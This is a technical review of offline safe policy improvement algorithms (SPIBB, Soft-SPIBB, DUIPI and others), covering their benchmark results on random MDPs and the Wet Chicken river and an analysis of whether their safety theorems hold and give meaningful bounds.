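| Algorithm and baseline | Mean, 3,000 decisions | Share above the baseline | Mean, 10,000 decisions | Share above the baseline |
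|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, estimated | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |

With 3,000 decisions, estimating the baseline raised SPIBB's failure rate from about 7% to 42% and Soft-SPIBB's from 1% to 24%, though SPIBB's mean was still marginally above the baseline. With 10,000 decisions, most of the difference disappeared. The network's imitation of the baseline averaged only 1.47 on the smaller datasets and 1.88 on the larger ones, so both algorithms had to make up a considerable loss before they could improve on the true baseline.

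## Nine algorithms on random MDPs and Wet Chicken

Scholl and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in 2022. They added DUIPI, R-MIN and two new variants of Soft-SPIBB to five algorithms from the earlier studies, and ran each of the nine 10,000 times on two benchmarks. These were the random MDP benchmark, with a second goal and a baseline of quality 0.9, and Wet Chicken, which simulates a small river and which they considered more realistic. Scholl's master's thesis describes the same experiments in more detail.

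In general, value-penalising methods had the highest mean performance, while policy-restricting methods did better in their worst runs, especially when data were scarce. Several algorithms were exceptions, including DUIPI on both benchmarks.

### The Wet Chicken river

In Wet Chicken, a person in a boat tries to stay as close as possible to a waterfall without going over it. The benchmark comes from a 2009 paper by Alexander Hans and Steffen Udluft. The river is a 5×5 grid of states, where x runs from 0 at the starting end to 4 at the edge of the waterfall, and y gives the lane, also from 0 to 4. The reward rises with x, to a maximum of 4 per step. A boat that goes over the edge starts again at (0, 0). The task never ends, so each dataset is one long trajectory.

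The person can drift, move one lane to the left, move one lane to the right, paddle back at half power (called "hold") or paddle back at full power. Holding moves the boat back by 1 and full power by 2. The river then adds its own movement:

x_new = round(x + a_x + v + τb), with v = 0.6y and b = 3.5 − v.

Here a_x is the effect of the paddling (0, −1 or −2), v is the stream, b is the strength of the turbulence, and τ is a random number between −1 and 1. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 4 means that the boat has gone over. The lanes differ considerably, as these figures calculated from the formula show:

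| Lane y | Stream | Turbulence | Chance of going over from x = 4 despite full paddling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ±3.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.6 | ±2.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.2 | ±2.3 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.8 | ±1.7 | 29% |
| 4 | 2.4 | ±1.1 | 45% |

The stream and the strongest turbulence add up to 3.5 in every lane, so a boat at x = 3 that paddles back at full power can't go over the waterfall on that step. The turbulence often throws it a long way back in the slow lanes, while in the fast lanes it often ends up at x = 4, where it is in danger of going over. Scholl found that the optimal policy is to head for (3, 3) and paddle back there.

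Scholl and colleagues designed the baseline by hand, without using the transition probabilities. They guessed that the best place was the middle of the river, at (2, 2), so their policy heads there and then paddles back at full power. Paddling back is too cautious, because the boat's next position averages x = 1.3, whereas holding would give an average of 2.2 and could not take it over the edge on that step either. To get data on more than one action per state, they made the policy choose at random 10% of the time, so it takes its preferred action with probability 0.92 and each of the other four with probability 0.02.

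The extended version of the paper reports a performance of 29.8 for this baseline, 20.7 for the uniform random policy and 43.1 for the optimal policy. With γ = 0.95, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 20, so these returns correspond to about 1.5, 1.0 and 2.2 per step. On the quality scale used for random MDPs, the Wet Chicken baseline would have η = 0.41. This leaves much more room for improvement than the random MDP baseline does, so the two sets of results may differ because of the baseline as well as the environment.

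Bad policies are also more common on Wet Chicken. Scholl sampled a million deterministic policies on each benchmark. On a random MDP, their returns formed a symmetric bell curve, but on Wet Chicken they ranged from about 3 to almost 42, with most near the low end. The baseline without its random actions scored about 30, better than the great majority of the sampled policies.

### The settings

Scholl and colleagues chose the settings by grid search:

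| Algorithm | Setting | Random MDPs | Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | None | – | – |
| RaMDP | Penalty κ | 0.05 | 2 |
| R-MIN | Count threshold N∧ | 3 | 3 |
| DUIPI | Penalty ξ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Π_b-SPIBB | Count threshold N∧ | 10 | 7 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | Count threshold N∧ | 10 | 7 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Error budget ε | 2 | 1 |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Error budget ε | 2 | 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Error budget ε | 1 | 0.5 |

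Scholl and colleagues fixed δ at 1 for the three Soft-SPIBB variants, which makes the guarantee meaningless, and tuned only ε.

Scholl chose the settings by plotting the full distribution of results for each one and judging by eye, rather than by maximising a single score. The first consideration was how often the policies fell below a strong baseline, and the second was how much they improved on it. For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB on random MDPs, the chosen ε is 1 in the text of the thesis but 2 in its list of settings and in both papers. If 2 is correct, the algorithm ran with a less cautious setting than Scholl had recommended.

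Scholl and colleagues also tried an error function for the Soft-SPIBB variants that accounts for how much the observed returns vary. It brought no significant improvement, so the results below use the simpler function based on the number of observations.

### The rankings

The papers present the results as curves, which support the following rankings:

| Algorithm | Random MDPs, mean | Random MDPs, 1%-CVaR | Wet Chicken, mean | Wet Chicken, 1%-CVaR |
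|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaMDP | Top, with DUIPI | Poor, especially on small datasets | Best | Behind the SPIBB family |
| DUIPI | Top, with RaMDP | Poor below 100 trajectories, then best | Among the worst | Fairly good |
| R-MIN | Poor at first, then catches up | Poor, especially on small datasets | Very poor at first, then much better | Behind the SPIBB family |
| Basic RL | About level with Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Worst | Among the worst | Worst |
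| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Just behind the top two | Best of the SPIBB family | Best of the SPIBB family | Best |
| Approx- and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Slightly lower | Close behind | Good | Close behind |
| Π_b- and Π≤b-SPIBB | Lowest | Weakest of the SPIBB family | Good, but weakest of the family | Weakest of the SPIBB family |

On random MDPs, RaMDP and DUIPI had the best mean performance with 20 or more trajectories according to the conference paper, or 50 or more according to Scholl's thesis. All the SPIBB algorithms did very well in the worst runs on small datasets. In those runs, Π≤b-SPIBB did somewhat better than Π_b-SPIBB, but both did worse than the Soft-SPIBB variants.

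On Wet Chicken, Basic RL's 1%-CVaR was too low to fit on the chart. The main change from random MDPs was that DUIPI's mean performance fell from the top to near the bottom. DUIPI compared better on its worst runs, and Scholl groups it with the SPIBB family as the methods whose 1%-CVaR Basic RL, RaMDP and R-MIN struggled to match.

With 10,000 runs, the 1%-CVaR is an average over only 100 policies, so Scholl checked its precision. On random MDPs, its standard error was between 0.003 and 0.006 on the normalised scale. On Wet Chicken, where the optimal policy is 13.3 better than the baseline, the standard error was mostly below 0.2 for the SPIBB family and between 0.2 and 0.7 for Basic RL, RaMDP and R-MIN. The large gaps between the two classes are therefore reliable, but the order within the SPIBB family is less certain on Wet Chicken, where those algorithms performed similarly.

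### Why the two classes differ

In some state of a random MDP, the baseline's usual action might be worth 0.6, and its only try of another action might have led straight to the goal. Basic RL would then estimate the other action's value as 1 and always take it. RaMDP, with κ = 0.05, would subtract 0.05 from that action's reward, which still leaves it far ahead of the usual action, so RaMDP would always take it too.

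The policy-restricting methods limit how much they rely on this one observation. Neither of the original SPIBB algorithms can raise the action's probability, and with the settings in the table, the three Soft-SPIBB variants can raise it by at most 0.29. If the action's true value is 0.4, RaMDP loses 0.2 in this state, and a Soft-SPIBB variant loses at most 0.06. The worst 1% of runs are those whose datasets lead to the most mistakes of this kind, or the most harmful ones.

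The same limit also reduces the gain from real improvements. If the action's true value is 0.8, RaMDP gains the full 0.2, while the Soft-SPIBB variants gain at most 0.06 and Π_b-SPIBB gains nothing. A penalty removes many of the weaker candidate changes and lets the algorithm make the rest in full, which improves mean performance as long as most of the remaining changes are improvements.

This difference should shrink as the dataset grows, because long runs of luck are rarer than short ones. DUIPI's results on random MDPs fit this prediction. It performed poorly in the worst runs with fewer than 100 trajectories, but was the best of the nine algorithms with more.

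### Caution can also raise the mean

Scholl and colleagues found it striking that several algorithms designed for safety had higher mean performance than Basic RL. They suggest that taking uncertainty into account also helps average performance.

To see how this can happen, suppose a state has one well-known action worth 0.5 and four rarely tried actions worth 0.4 each. The estimates for the rare actions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. At least one of these estimates exceeds 0.5 in about half of all datasets, so Basic RL gets 0.45 on average. Subtracting a penalty of 0.1 from each rare action's estimate reduces this to 9% of datasets and raises the average to 0.49. The penalty would lower the average if the rare actions were usually better than the known one, but the actions a reasonable baseline rarely takes tend to be worse.

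The evidence that safe algorithms improve on Basic RL is stronger on Wet Chicken than on random MDPs. On random MDPs, only RaMDP and DUIPI clearly beat Basic RL's mean, and both original SPIBB algorithms fell below it. On Wet Chicken, RaMDP and the whole SPIBB family beat it. One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm there. At (3, 3), for example, drifting takes the boat over the waterfall 59% of the time, so a single lucky attempt in the data can make Basic RL badly overestimate that action. After each fall, the boat needs at least three sideways moves to get back to its lane.

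### DUIPI's repair and its trouble on the river

DUIPI's results depend heavily on how it estimates transition probabilities. Its Bayesian prior works as if every action had already led to every state 0.1 times, which adds up to 5 imaginary observations per action in a random MDP with 50 states. If an action has one real observation, which led to the goal, DUIPI estimates the probability of reaching the goal at 1.1/6, or 18%, while Basic RL would estimate it at 100%. If all other states are worth 0.6, the action's estimated value is then about 0.65 rather than 1. The prior probably explains a large part of DUIPI's advantage over RaMDP in the worst runs.

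The prior also explains why the original DUIPI, unlike the repaired version, sometimes chose untried actions. When an action has no real observations, DUIPI relies only on the imaginary ones and treats the action as a jump to a random state. In the same example, with two goals among the 50 states, such a jump would be worth about 0.59, nearly as much as a typical known action. With ξ = 0.1, DUIPI's penalty for it would be only about 0.02.

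The tuning results support this account. On random MDPs, Scholl settled on ξ = 0.5 for the original DUIPI but 0.1 for the repaired one. The original apparently needed a much larger penalty on every action to avoid unseen ones.

The repaired DUIPI's low mean on Wet Chicken is harder to explain, because the river's uneven turbulence should have suited a method that estimates each action's variance separately. Scholl and colleagues suspect that DUIPI had trouble estimating the variance in a more complex environment.

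The variance formula may explain this. It treats the errors in an action's transition probabilities as independent, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so if one is too high, others must be too low. Suppose an action has 50 observations, half of which led to a state worth 30 and half to a state worth 32. Because the two outcomes are nearly equal, the standard error of the estimated value is only about 0.14. DUIPI's formula gives 3.1, because it treats each outcome as a separate uncertain gain of about 30. With ξ = 0.5, the penalty is about 1.5, which is most of the difference between the two states' values.

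A penalty this large favours whichever action has the most data, which is normally the baseline's preferred one. DUIPI would then stay close to the baseline, as a policy-restricting method does, so it would have few very bad runs but improve little. That matches its low mean and fairly good worst runs. In a separate experiment with a larger ξ, DUIPI returned the baseline without its random actions until the dataset was very large. The formula has the same flaw on random MDPs, but ξ was only a fifth as large there, so the flaw probably did less harm. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by running DUIPI with the full covariances on Wet Chicken.

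### The other exceptions

R-MIN is a value-penalising method, but its mean performance was poor on small datasets. With ten trajectories on a random MDP, nearly every action has three or fewer observations, so R-MIN assigns it the worst possible value. In many states all the actions then have the same value, and R-MIN has no basis for choosing between them, whereas SPIBB would copy the baseline. A penalty therefore improves mean performance only if it preserves some of the information in the estimates.

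Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is an exception in the other direction because it restricts the policy but has a mean close to the top. Its tuned budget was exactly half that of Approx-Soft-SPIBB on both benchmarks. Approx-Soft-SPIBB can use only half of its budget on the action whose probability it raises, so the first increase in a state has the same limit in both algorithms.

Approx-Soft-SPIBB and Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB differ in whether lowering an action's probability uses up budget. On a random MDP, taking 0.2 of probability away from an action with two observations uses about a quarter of Approx-Soft-SPIBB's budget. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB uses none, which leaves more for further improvements. The same relaxation helped Π≤b-SPIBB outperform Π_b-SPIBB. Dropping a rare action on weak evidence seldom did much harm in these tests, probably because both baselines chose their rare actions largely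 at random.

The original SPIBB algorithms came last in their family on both measures. Nadjahi and colleagues had already found that they performed worse than Approx-Soft-SPIBB on random MDPs, and the reasons are probably the same on Wet Chicken. In Wet Chicken, the Soft-SPIBB variants need about 44 observations before they can move all the probability to one action in a single step, compared with eight for SPIBB.

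Scholl also tried a continuous version of the river, where x can take any value and a neural network estimates the action values. The baseline had a mean of 2.41, and each algorithm had 100 runs:

| Algorithm | Mean, 3,000 steps | Mean, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning with no safety mechanism | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| RaMDP | 1.90 | 1.77 |
| SPIBB | 2.47 | 2.48 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 2.45 | 2.46 |
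| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 2.45 | 2.47 |

RaMDP had the best mean on the discrete river, but here it fell well below the baseline, and more data did not help. Scholl could not search the settings thoroughly, so a better penalty might have improved the result. However, a penalty based on the number of observations only addresses errors due to small samples, and a neural network introduces other errors. Staying close to the baseline limits the damage from both kinds of error.

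## Whether the guarantees hold and whether they say anything

The rankings so far come from simulations, but some of the algorithms also have a theorem that limits how far the new policy can fall below the baseline. Such a theorem is useful only if its proof is correct and the limit is smaller than the largest loss any policy could cause. Experimenters can also count how often new policies lose more than the limit, but the count means little if no policy could lose that much.

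Soft-SPIBB's original proof relies on a false assumption. At the benchmark settings, the valid theorems for SPIBB and the repaired Soft-SPIBB allowed losses larger than any policy could cause.

### The gap in Soft-SPIBB's proof

Nadjahi and colleagues wanted a safety theorem for the full Soft-SPIBB algorithm, which runs many improvement steps. The difficulty is that errors accumulate. The estimated value of an action contains the error in that action's own transition probabilities, plus the discounted errors in the values of the next states, which contain errors from the states after them. To keep the total under control, they assumed that there is a constant κ below 1/γ such that, for every state-action pair,

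Σ_{s′,a′} e_P(s′,a′) π_b(a′|s′) P*(s′|s,a) ≤ κ e_P(s,a).

The left side is the average uncertainty of the next state-action pair under the baseline policy. If uncertainty grows by a factor of at most κ per step and discounting multiplies it by γ, the total is at most 1 + κγ + (κγ)² + … times the initial uncertainty. This sum is finite only if κγ is below 1.

Scholl and colleagues refuted the assumption with a small environment in which the starting state has one action, leading to one of n end states with equal probability. If the data contain N trips, each end state is observed N/n times on average. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so the average error at the end states is at least √n times the error at the start. The assumption therefore fails whenever √n is greater than 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, 1/γ is about 1.05, so two end states are enough.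 More data do not help, because the counts at the start and at the ends grow together.

The same thing happens wherever one action leads to several states that the agent rarely reaches in any other way. Scholl also raises a simpler objection. An action with no observations has an infinite error, so the assumption fails for every state-action pair that can lead to it. Capping the error of unobserved actions at 2, the largest possible distance between two probability distributions, removes this objection but not the counterexample.

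The assumption also failed on the random MDPs that Nadjahi and colleagues had used in their experiments. Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and dataset for which it held at every state-action pair when the discount factor γ was above 0.6, and the benchmark uses 0.95. At 0.95 with the cap, Scholl found that at least 30 of the 200 pairs violated the inequality, even with 10,000 trajectories, five times the largest dataset in the benchmark. At γ = 0.7, at least 10 pairs still violated it.

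This removes the proof of safety, which Simão and colleagues had also cited, but it does not show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. The counterexample has only one action, so every algorithm must return the baseline policy and cannot do worse than it. Soft-SPIBB's good worst-case results on random MDPs are still experimental evidence of its safety.

The theorem would have said little about those experiments even if the assumption had been true. Its largest term allows a loss of

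(1 + γ) ε V_max / ((1 − γ)² (1 − κγ)),

where V_max is the largest possible expected return in absolute terms. With γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and the benchmark's budget of ε = 2, this is at least 1,560.

### The corrected theorem

Nadjahi and colleagues' second theorem does not need this assumption. As corrected by Scholl and colleagues, it limits Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB's loss to εG_max/(1 − γ) in every state at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible return. The new policy must keep to the error budget and be "advantageous", meaning no worse than the baseline in any state when judged by the observed returns.

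The proof splits the difference between the two policies into a part predicted from the observed returns and the error in that prediction. The advantageous condition ensures that the predicted part is nonnegative. The budget limits the error to εG_max per step, and the discounted number of steps is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95.

The original version of this theorem used action values from the estimated model instead of observed returns, and V_max instead of G_max. V_max can be too small because a single lucky or unlucky trajectory can have a return outside the range of expected returns. The correction also removed the proof for the one-step versions of Soft-SPIBB, because these are advantageous according to the estimated model rather than the observed returns.

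The returns used for each state-action pair must also be independent. If the task has separate episodes, using one return per episode is enough. Wet Chicken is a single endless trajectory, so the returns from two nearby visits to the same state share most of their future rewards. Scholl estimates the correlation between returns from visits h steps apart as γʰ, and proposes skipping visits until it falls to a chosen limit. A limit of 0.01 requires a gap of at least 90 steps, so a trajectory of a million steps supplies at most about 11,000 usable returns for any one state-action pair.

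### What the theorems allowed at the benchmark settings

Π_b-SPIBB's theorem does not depend on the false assumption. If the baseline collected the data, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) × log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ),

minus any improvement that the estimated model predicts. The gridworld has 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and V_max = 1. For a count threshold of N∧ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the calculation is:

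1. The logarithm of 2 × 25 × 4 × 2²⁵/0.05 is about 25.6.
2. The square root of (2/10) × 25.6 is about 2.26.
3. The factor in front is 4/0.05 = 80, so ζ is about 181.

The theorem allows a loss of 181 in an environment where no return can exceed 1. The baseline's return is 0.4, so no policy could cause a loss greater than 0.4. Subtracting the predicted improvement changes the allowed loss by at most 1.

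The 2.26 in the second step is the margin of error for the transition probabilities, and a margin above 2 excludes no possible transition probabilities. Laroche and colleagues made the same criticism of Petrik and colleagues' earlier theorem for Basic RL, but their own theorem gives no stronger guarantee at N∧ = 10.

Lowering the permitted loss to 0.4 would require a threshold of about 2 million observations per state-action pair, and lowering it to 0.05 would require about 131 million. The largest gridworld dataset had 10,000 trajectories, or very roughly 200,000 decisions in total.

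The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives similar results:

| Algorithm | Benchmark | Setting | Permitted loss | Largest possible loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π_b-SPIBB | Gridworld | N∧ = 10 | 181 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Π_b-SPIBB | Random MDPs | N∧ = 10 | 236 | Below 1 | 95% |
| Π_b-SPIBB | Wet Chicken | N∧ = 7 | About 4,300 | About 27 | 95% |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Random MDPs | ε = 2, δ = 1 | 40 | Below 1 | 0% |
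| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Wet Chicken | ε = 1, δ = 1 | 800 | About 27 | 0% |

A user can shift the rewards so that the possible returns are centred on zero, which halves V_max and G_max if all returns are positive. The Wet Chicken figures already include this shift. The shift would halve the other figures, but they would still be vacuous.

The zero confidence for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB comes from its tuned setting of δ = 1. Scholl found the same value in the code of Nadjahi and colleagues, whose paper does not mention it. With DUIPI's tuned settings, its lower bound on an action's value would hold with a probability of only 54% on random MDPs (ξ = 0.1) and 69% on Wet Chicken (ξ = 0.5) if its assumptions were correct.

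Laroche and colleagues wrote that their theory predicted SPIBB's worst-case score on random MDPs, which was about −0.5 against a strong baseline. In the running example, that score is a loss of 0.02. The theorem allows a loss of 236, so it is consistent with every possible result, including this one.

The permitted loss is so large partly because the proof assumes that estimation errors do harm at every step, which accounts for a factor of 20. The proof also allows for moves from any cell to all 25 cells, although a move on the grid has at most four outcomes. This adds the 2²⁵ in the logarithm, but removing it would only reduce 181 to 103. Laroche and colleagues also suspect, but did not prove, that a factor of 2 in the proof is unnecessary. Later work has reduced the required thresholds with tighter proofs.

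Guarantees may have to be somewhat loose on ordinary problems because they must also hold in the worst environment. Petrik and colleagues proved a related bound on how far their regret-minimising method can fall short of the optimal policy. They also constructed an environment in which the method keeps the baseline policy and falls short by as much as the bound allows.

### A test with meaningful limits

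The benchmark runs could not have violated these limits, because the limits allowed losses at least as large as the environment makes possible. Scholl and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on the Wet Chicken river with stricter settings. The baseline acted at random on 20% of steps instead of 10% and had a return of 29.5. They trained each algorithm on 10,000 datasets of each size and chose the settings so that each limit should hold in at least 99% of runs.

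For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the budget ε was reduced from 1 to 0.01. Returns on the river lie between 0 and 80, so G_max is 40 after centring, and the permitted loss is 0.01 × 40 × 20 = 8. The theorem then guarantees a return of at least 21.5, only slightly above the 20.7 obtained by choosing actions uniformly at random.

They had to leave out Π_b-SPIBB. Solving its formula for the threshold gives

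N∧ = 32V_max² log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²),

and they report that a permitted loss of 8 with δ = 0.05 requires N∧ = 1,832,114. Their printed formula omits the square on V_max and would give only about 103,000. With the square and their rounded value of V_max ≈ 20, the answer is about 2.07 million. The reported number matches the correct formula if V_max is about 18.8, so the missing square is probably a misprint rather than an error in the calculation.

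Both figures are impractical. Suppose the boat spends 5% of its time in some state, where the baseline takes each of its less favoured actions 4% of the time. Each of these actions would appear in the data about once in 500 steps, so reaching the threshold would take around 900 million steps. Until then, Π_b-SPIBB would leave the baseline's choices in that state unchanged.

The table shows the results for the other two algorithms. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB appears twice, once with an error function based on Hoeffding's inequality and once with one based on an inequality by Maurer and Pontil.

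| Steps in the dataset | Adv, Hoeffding: 1%-CVaR | Adv, Maurer–Pontil: 1%-CVaR | Guaranteed return for both | DUIPI: 1%-CVaR | DUIPI: guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
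| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The optimal policy has a return of 43.1. Even with a million steps on a river with only 25 states, the Hoeffding version gained 2.6 of the possible 13.6 in its worst runs. The guarantee for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB stays at 21.5 with any amount of data, because it depends on ε, not the dataset's size. More data only lets the algorithm change more of the policy within the same budget.

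### Why no run violated its limit

None of the policies fell below its guaranteed return, although the settings allowed failures in up to 1% of runs, or 100 out of 10,000. By the rule of three, the true failure rate at each dataset size was probably below 0.03%.

This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a maximum failure rate, but it means the limits were looser than they had to be. For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the average return in the worst 1% of runs was 8 to 14 above the guaranteed return. It was slightly above the baseline at every dataset size, so fewer than 1% of the policies were worse than the baseline, and a guarantee of no loss would have held with 99% confidence in this test.

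The policies were safe largely because the small budget hardly let them change. With δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's error for an action with N observations is 4.5/√N. In a dataset of a million steps, the state where the boat spends 5% of its time has about 42,000 observations of the baseline's preferred action and about 2,000 of each of the others. The errors are 0.022 and 0.10, so a budget of 0.01 allows only about 8% of the probability to be moved from the preferred action to another. Moving all of it between two equally well-observed actions would require about 810,000 observations of each. That is the same order of magnitude as Π_b-SPIBB's threshold, but Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB can make small changes with much less data.

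Scholl also tested one-step Approx-Soft-SPIBB, modified so that the corrected theorem covers it, and got nearly identical results. The constraints allow so little change to the policy that a single improvement step is probably enough to find the best permitted one.

Scholl tried to tighten the guarantee by adding the predicted part of the difference to the guaranteed return. The proof uses only the fact that this part is not negative, but its size in the starting state is easy to calculate. The largest gain was 0.27, which reduced the permitted loss from 8 to 7.73.

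### A better error estimate

Replacing the error function helped much more. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of observations, N, and the range of possible returns, so its bound must hold even when returns vary as much as that range permits. The Maurer–Pontil inequality also uses the variance in the data. Its error has one term that is proportional to the standard deviation and shrinks as 1/√N, and another that shrinks as 1/N regardless of the variance.

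Suppose the returns after some action have a standard deviation of 8, a tenth of their range. With the test's settings, the two errors are:

| Observations | Hoeffding | Maurer–Pontil |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

The second term makes Maurer–Pontil worse on small samples, but with 10,000 observations of an action its error is about a third of Hoeffding's, so the same error budget allows about three times as much change to the policy. This explains why the two versions performed alike with up to 10,000 steps in the whole dataset and why Maurer–Pontil was well ahead at a million. It would also explain why the same error function did not significantly improve results in the main benchmarks, if most actions there had few observations.

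Scholl's main runs did not skip nearby visits, so they did not meet the theorem's requirement of independent returns. In a separate run with the Maurer–Pontil version, Scholl limited the correlation to 0.01. The policies stayed closer to the baseline but performed better than those from the unrestricted Hoeffding version. Again, no policy fell below its guaranteed return.

Reducing the permitted loss lowers performance more than raising the confidence level does. Halving ε to 0.005 raises the guaranteed return to 25.5. With a million steps, it lowered the 1%-CVaR from 32.1 to 30.9 for Hoeffding and from 35.4 to 33.2 for Maurer–Pontil. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowered them only to 31.9 and 34.9. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, the stricter value increases Hoeffding's error by only 11%, while halving ε has the same effect as doubling every error.

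### DUIPI's guarantee

On large datasets, DUIPI had by far the best combination of performance and guarantee. With up to 50,000 steps of data, its policy was the baseline without the baseline's random actions. With 500,000 steps, it guaranteed a return of 37.2, which is 7.7 above the baseline's. The theorem for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB can never guarantee an improvement, because the return it guarantees is always below the baseline's.

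Raising the required confidence from 99% to 99.9% did not change DUIPI's performance with a million steps. With 500,000 steps, it lowered the 1%-CVaR from 37.7 to 35.4. With less data, DUIPI again returned the baseline without its random actions.

DUIPI's guarantee, unlike the other two, is only approximate, because it assumes that action values are normally distributed and uses a simplified variance formula. Its stated confidence also applies to each action value separately, while the guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality covers all 125 state-action pairs at once.

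Scholl checked the runs individually and found no violation at the 99% level. The returns often looked roughly normally distributed, which gives some support to the normality assumption. DUIPI's approximations may even have made it more cautious on this river, because treating the transition probabilities as independent can greatly overstate the variance.

In other environments, ignoring correlations can make DUIPI overconfident. One example is an environment with one state and one action, where only the average reward is unknown. With γ = 0.95, the value is 20 times the reward, so any error in the estimated reward is also multiplied by 20. DUIPI treats the errors at different steps as independent, although they are all the same error, so it multiplies the standard deviation by only 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 3.2. A lower bound that DUIPI computes for 99% confidence would then hold only about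 65% of the time.

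## Lower count thresholds on three environments

On the gridworld, SPIBB's theorem requires about 2 million observations of a state-action pair before its bound on the loss is smaller than the largest possible loss. In 2023, Wienhöft and colleagues reduced this requirement with a tighter proof of the same kind of guarantee, without changing the algorithm. They then ran SPIBB on three environments with the lower thresholds the new proof allows.

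### One move as a chain of two-way choices

The standard threshold grows linearly with the number of states because its margin of error must hold for all 2^|S| sets of states that an action might lead to.

Wienhöft and colleagues avoid this by splitting each transition into a series of choices between two outcomes. A gridworld move, with its probabilities of 0.75 for the chosen direction, 0.1 for each side and 0.05 for backwards, becomes this chain:

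1. The agent goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.75. Otherwise, it passes to an intermediate state.
2. From there, it slips left with probability 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. Otherwise, it passes to a second intermediate state.
3. From there, it slips right with probability 0.1/0.15 = 0.67, and otherwise goes backwards.

The probability of going backwards is still 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.05. The intermediate states have no rewards, no discounting and only one action, so every policy keeps its value. The chain is needed only for the proof, so users can run SPIBB on the original data without constructing it.

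Each action now has at most two outcomes, which replaces 2^|S| by 2² = 4. In exchange, the environment has more states, up to |S|²|A| in total. In the formula for the threshold, log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) therefore becomes log(8|S|²|A|²/δ):

N∧ (two-successor) = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log(8|S|²|A|²/δ).

This threshold grows only logarithmically with the number of states. It is no higher than the standard one whenever 2^|S| is at least 4|S||A|. With four actions, this holds for seven or more states. Chains of three-way choices would give the same threshold, and choices among more outcomes would give a higher one. Wienhöft and colleagues used two-way choices because they allow a further improvement.

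### The beta interval

Estimating the probability of one of two outcomes is like estimating the bias of a coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, then after k₁ heads and k₂ tails the plausible values follow a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. This distribution gives an exact interval for the bias, whereas the standard proof uses a general inequality that is looser. The interval is widest when heads and tails are equally common, so the proof uses that case for every action:

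ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2x), where x is the point below which a beta distribution with both parameters equal to N∧/2 + 1 has probability δ/(2|S|²|A|²).

As with the other theorems, any improvement predicted by the estimated model is subtracted from this loss. The formula can't be solved directly for N∧, so a program searches for the smallest threshold that gives the desired ζ. The printed theorem omits the 2 in front of x, which must be a misprint. Without the 2, the permitted loss could never fall below 40 when V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, however much data there was, because x never exceeds one half.

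The beta interval also slightly changes what the guarantee means. It assumes a prior over the transition probabilities, so the stated confidence is an average over environments drawn from that prior, whereas the standard theorem holds for each environment separately.

### How much data the new bounds save

Wienhöft and colleagues compare the thresholds on a hypothetical environment with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1. The factor in front of the logarithm is then 32/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 1.28 million. With 100 states, the logarithm is 78.3 in the standard formula and 16.4 in the two-successor formula, so the thresholds are about 100 million and 21 million. The same calculation for other sizes gives the following numbers of observations per state-action pair:

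| States | Standard | Two-successor | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 376 | 347 million | 24 million | 19 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 22 million |

The paper states that the two-successor threshold is lower than the standard one by a factor of 10 for around a hundred states, but its formulas give a factor of 4.8, or 6.3 with the beta interval. The two-successor bound reaches a factor of 10 at about 250 states. The reduction is still large and grows with the size of the environment.

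### A possible gap in the proof

Later links in a chain get less data than the first. Of 100 moves in a given direction on the gridworld, about 25 reach the second choice and 15 the third, so an action can pass the threshold while its later links have far too little data to pass. Wienhöft and colleagues therefore treat the intermediate states as bootstrapped, which seems harmless because there is no action to choose there.

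However, SPIBB's safety proof treats a free choice and the bootstrapped steps after it as one long action. That long action ends in one of possibly many original next states, but the proof still uses the margin for two outcomes, so the margin seems to cover only the first step.

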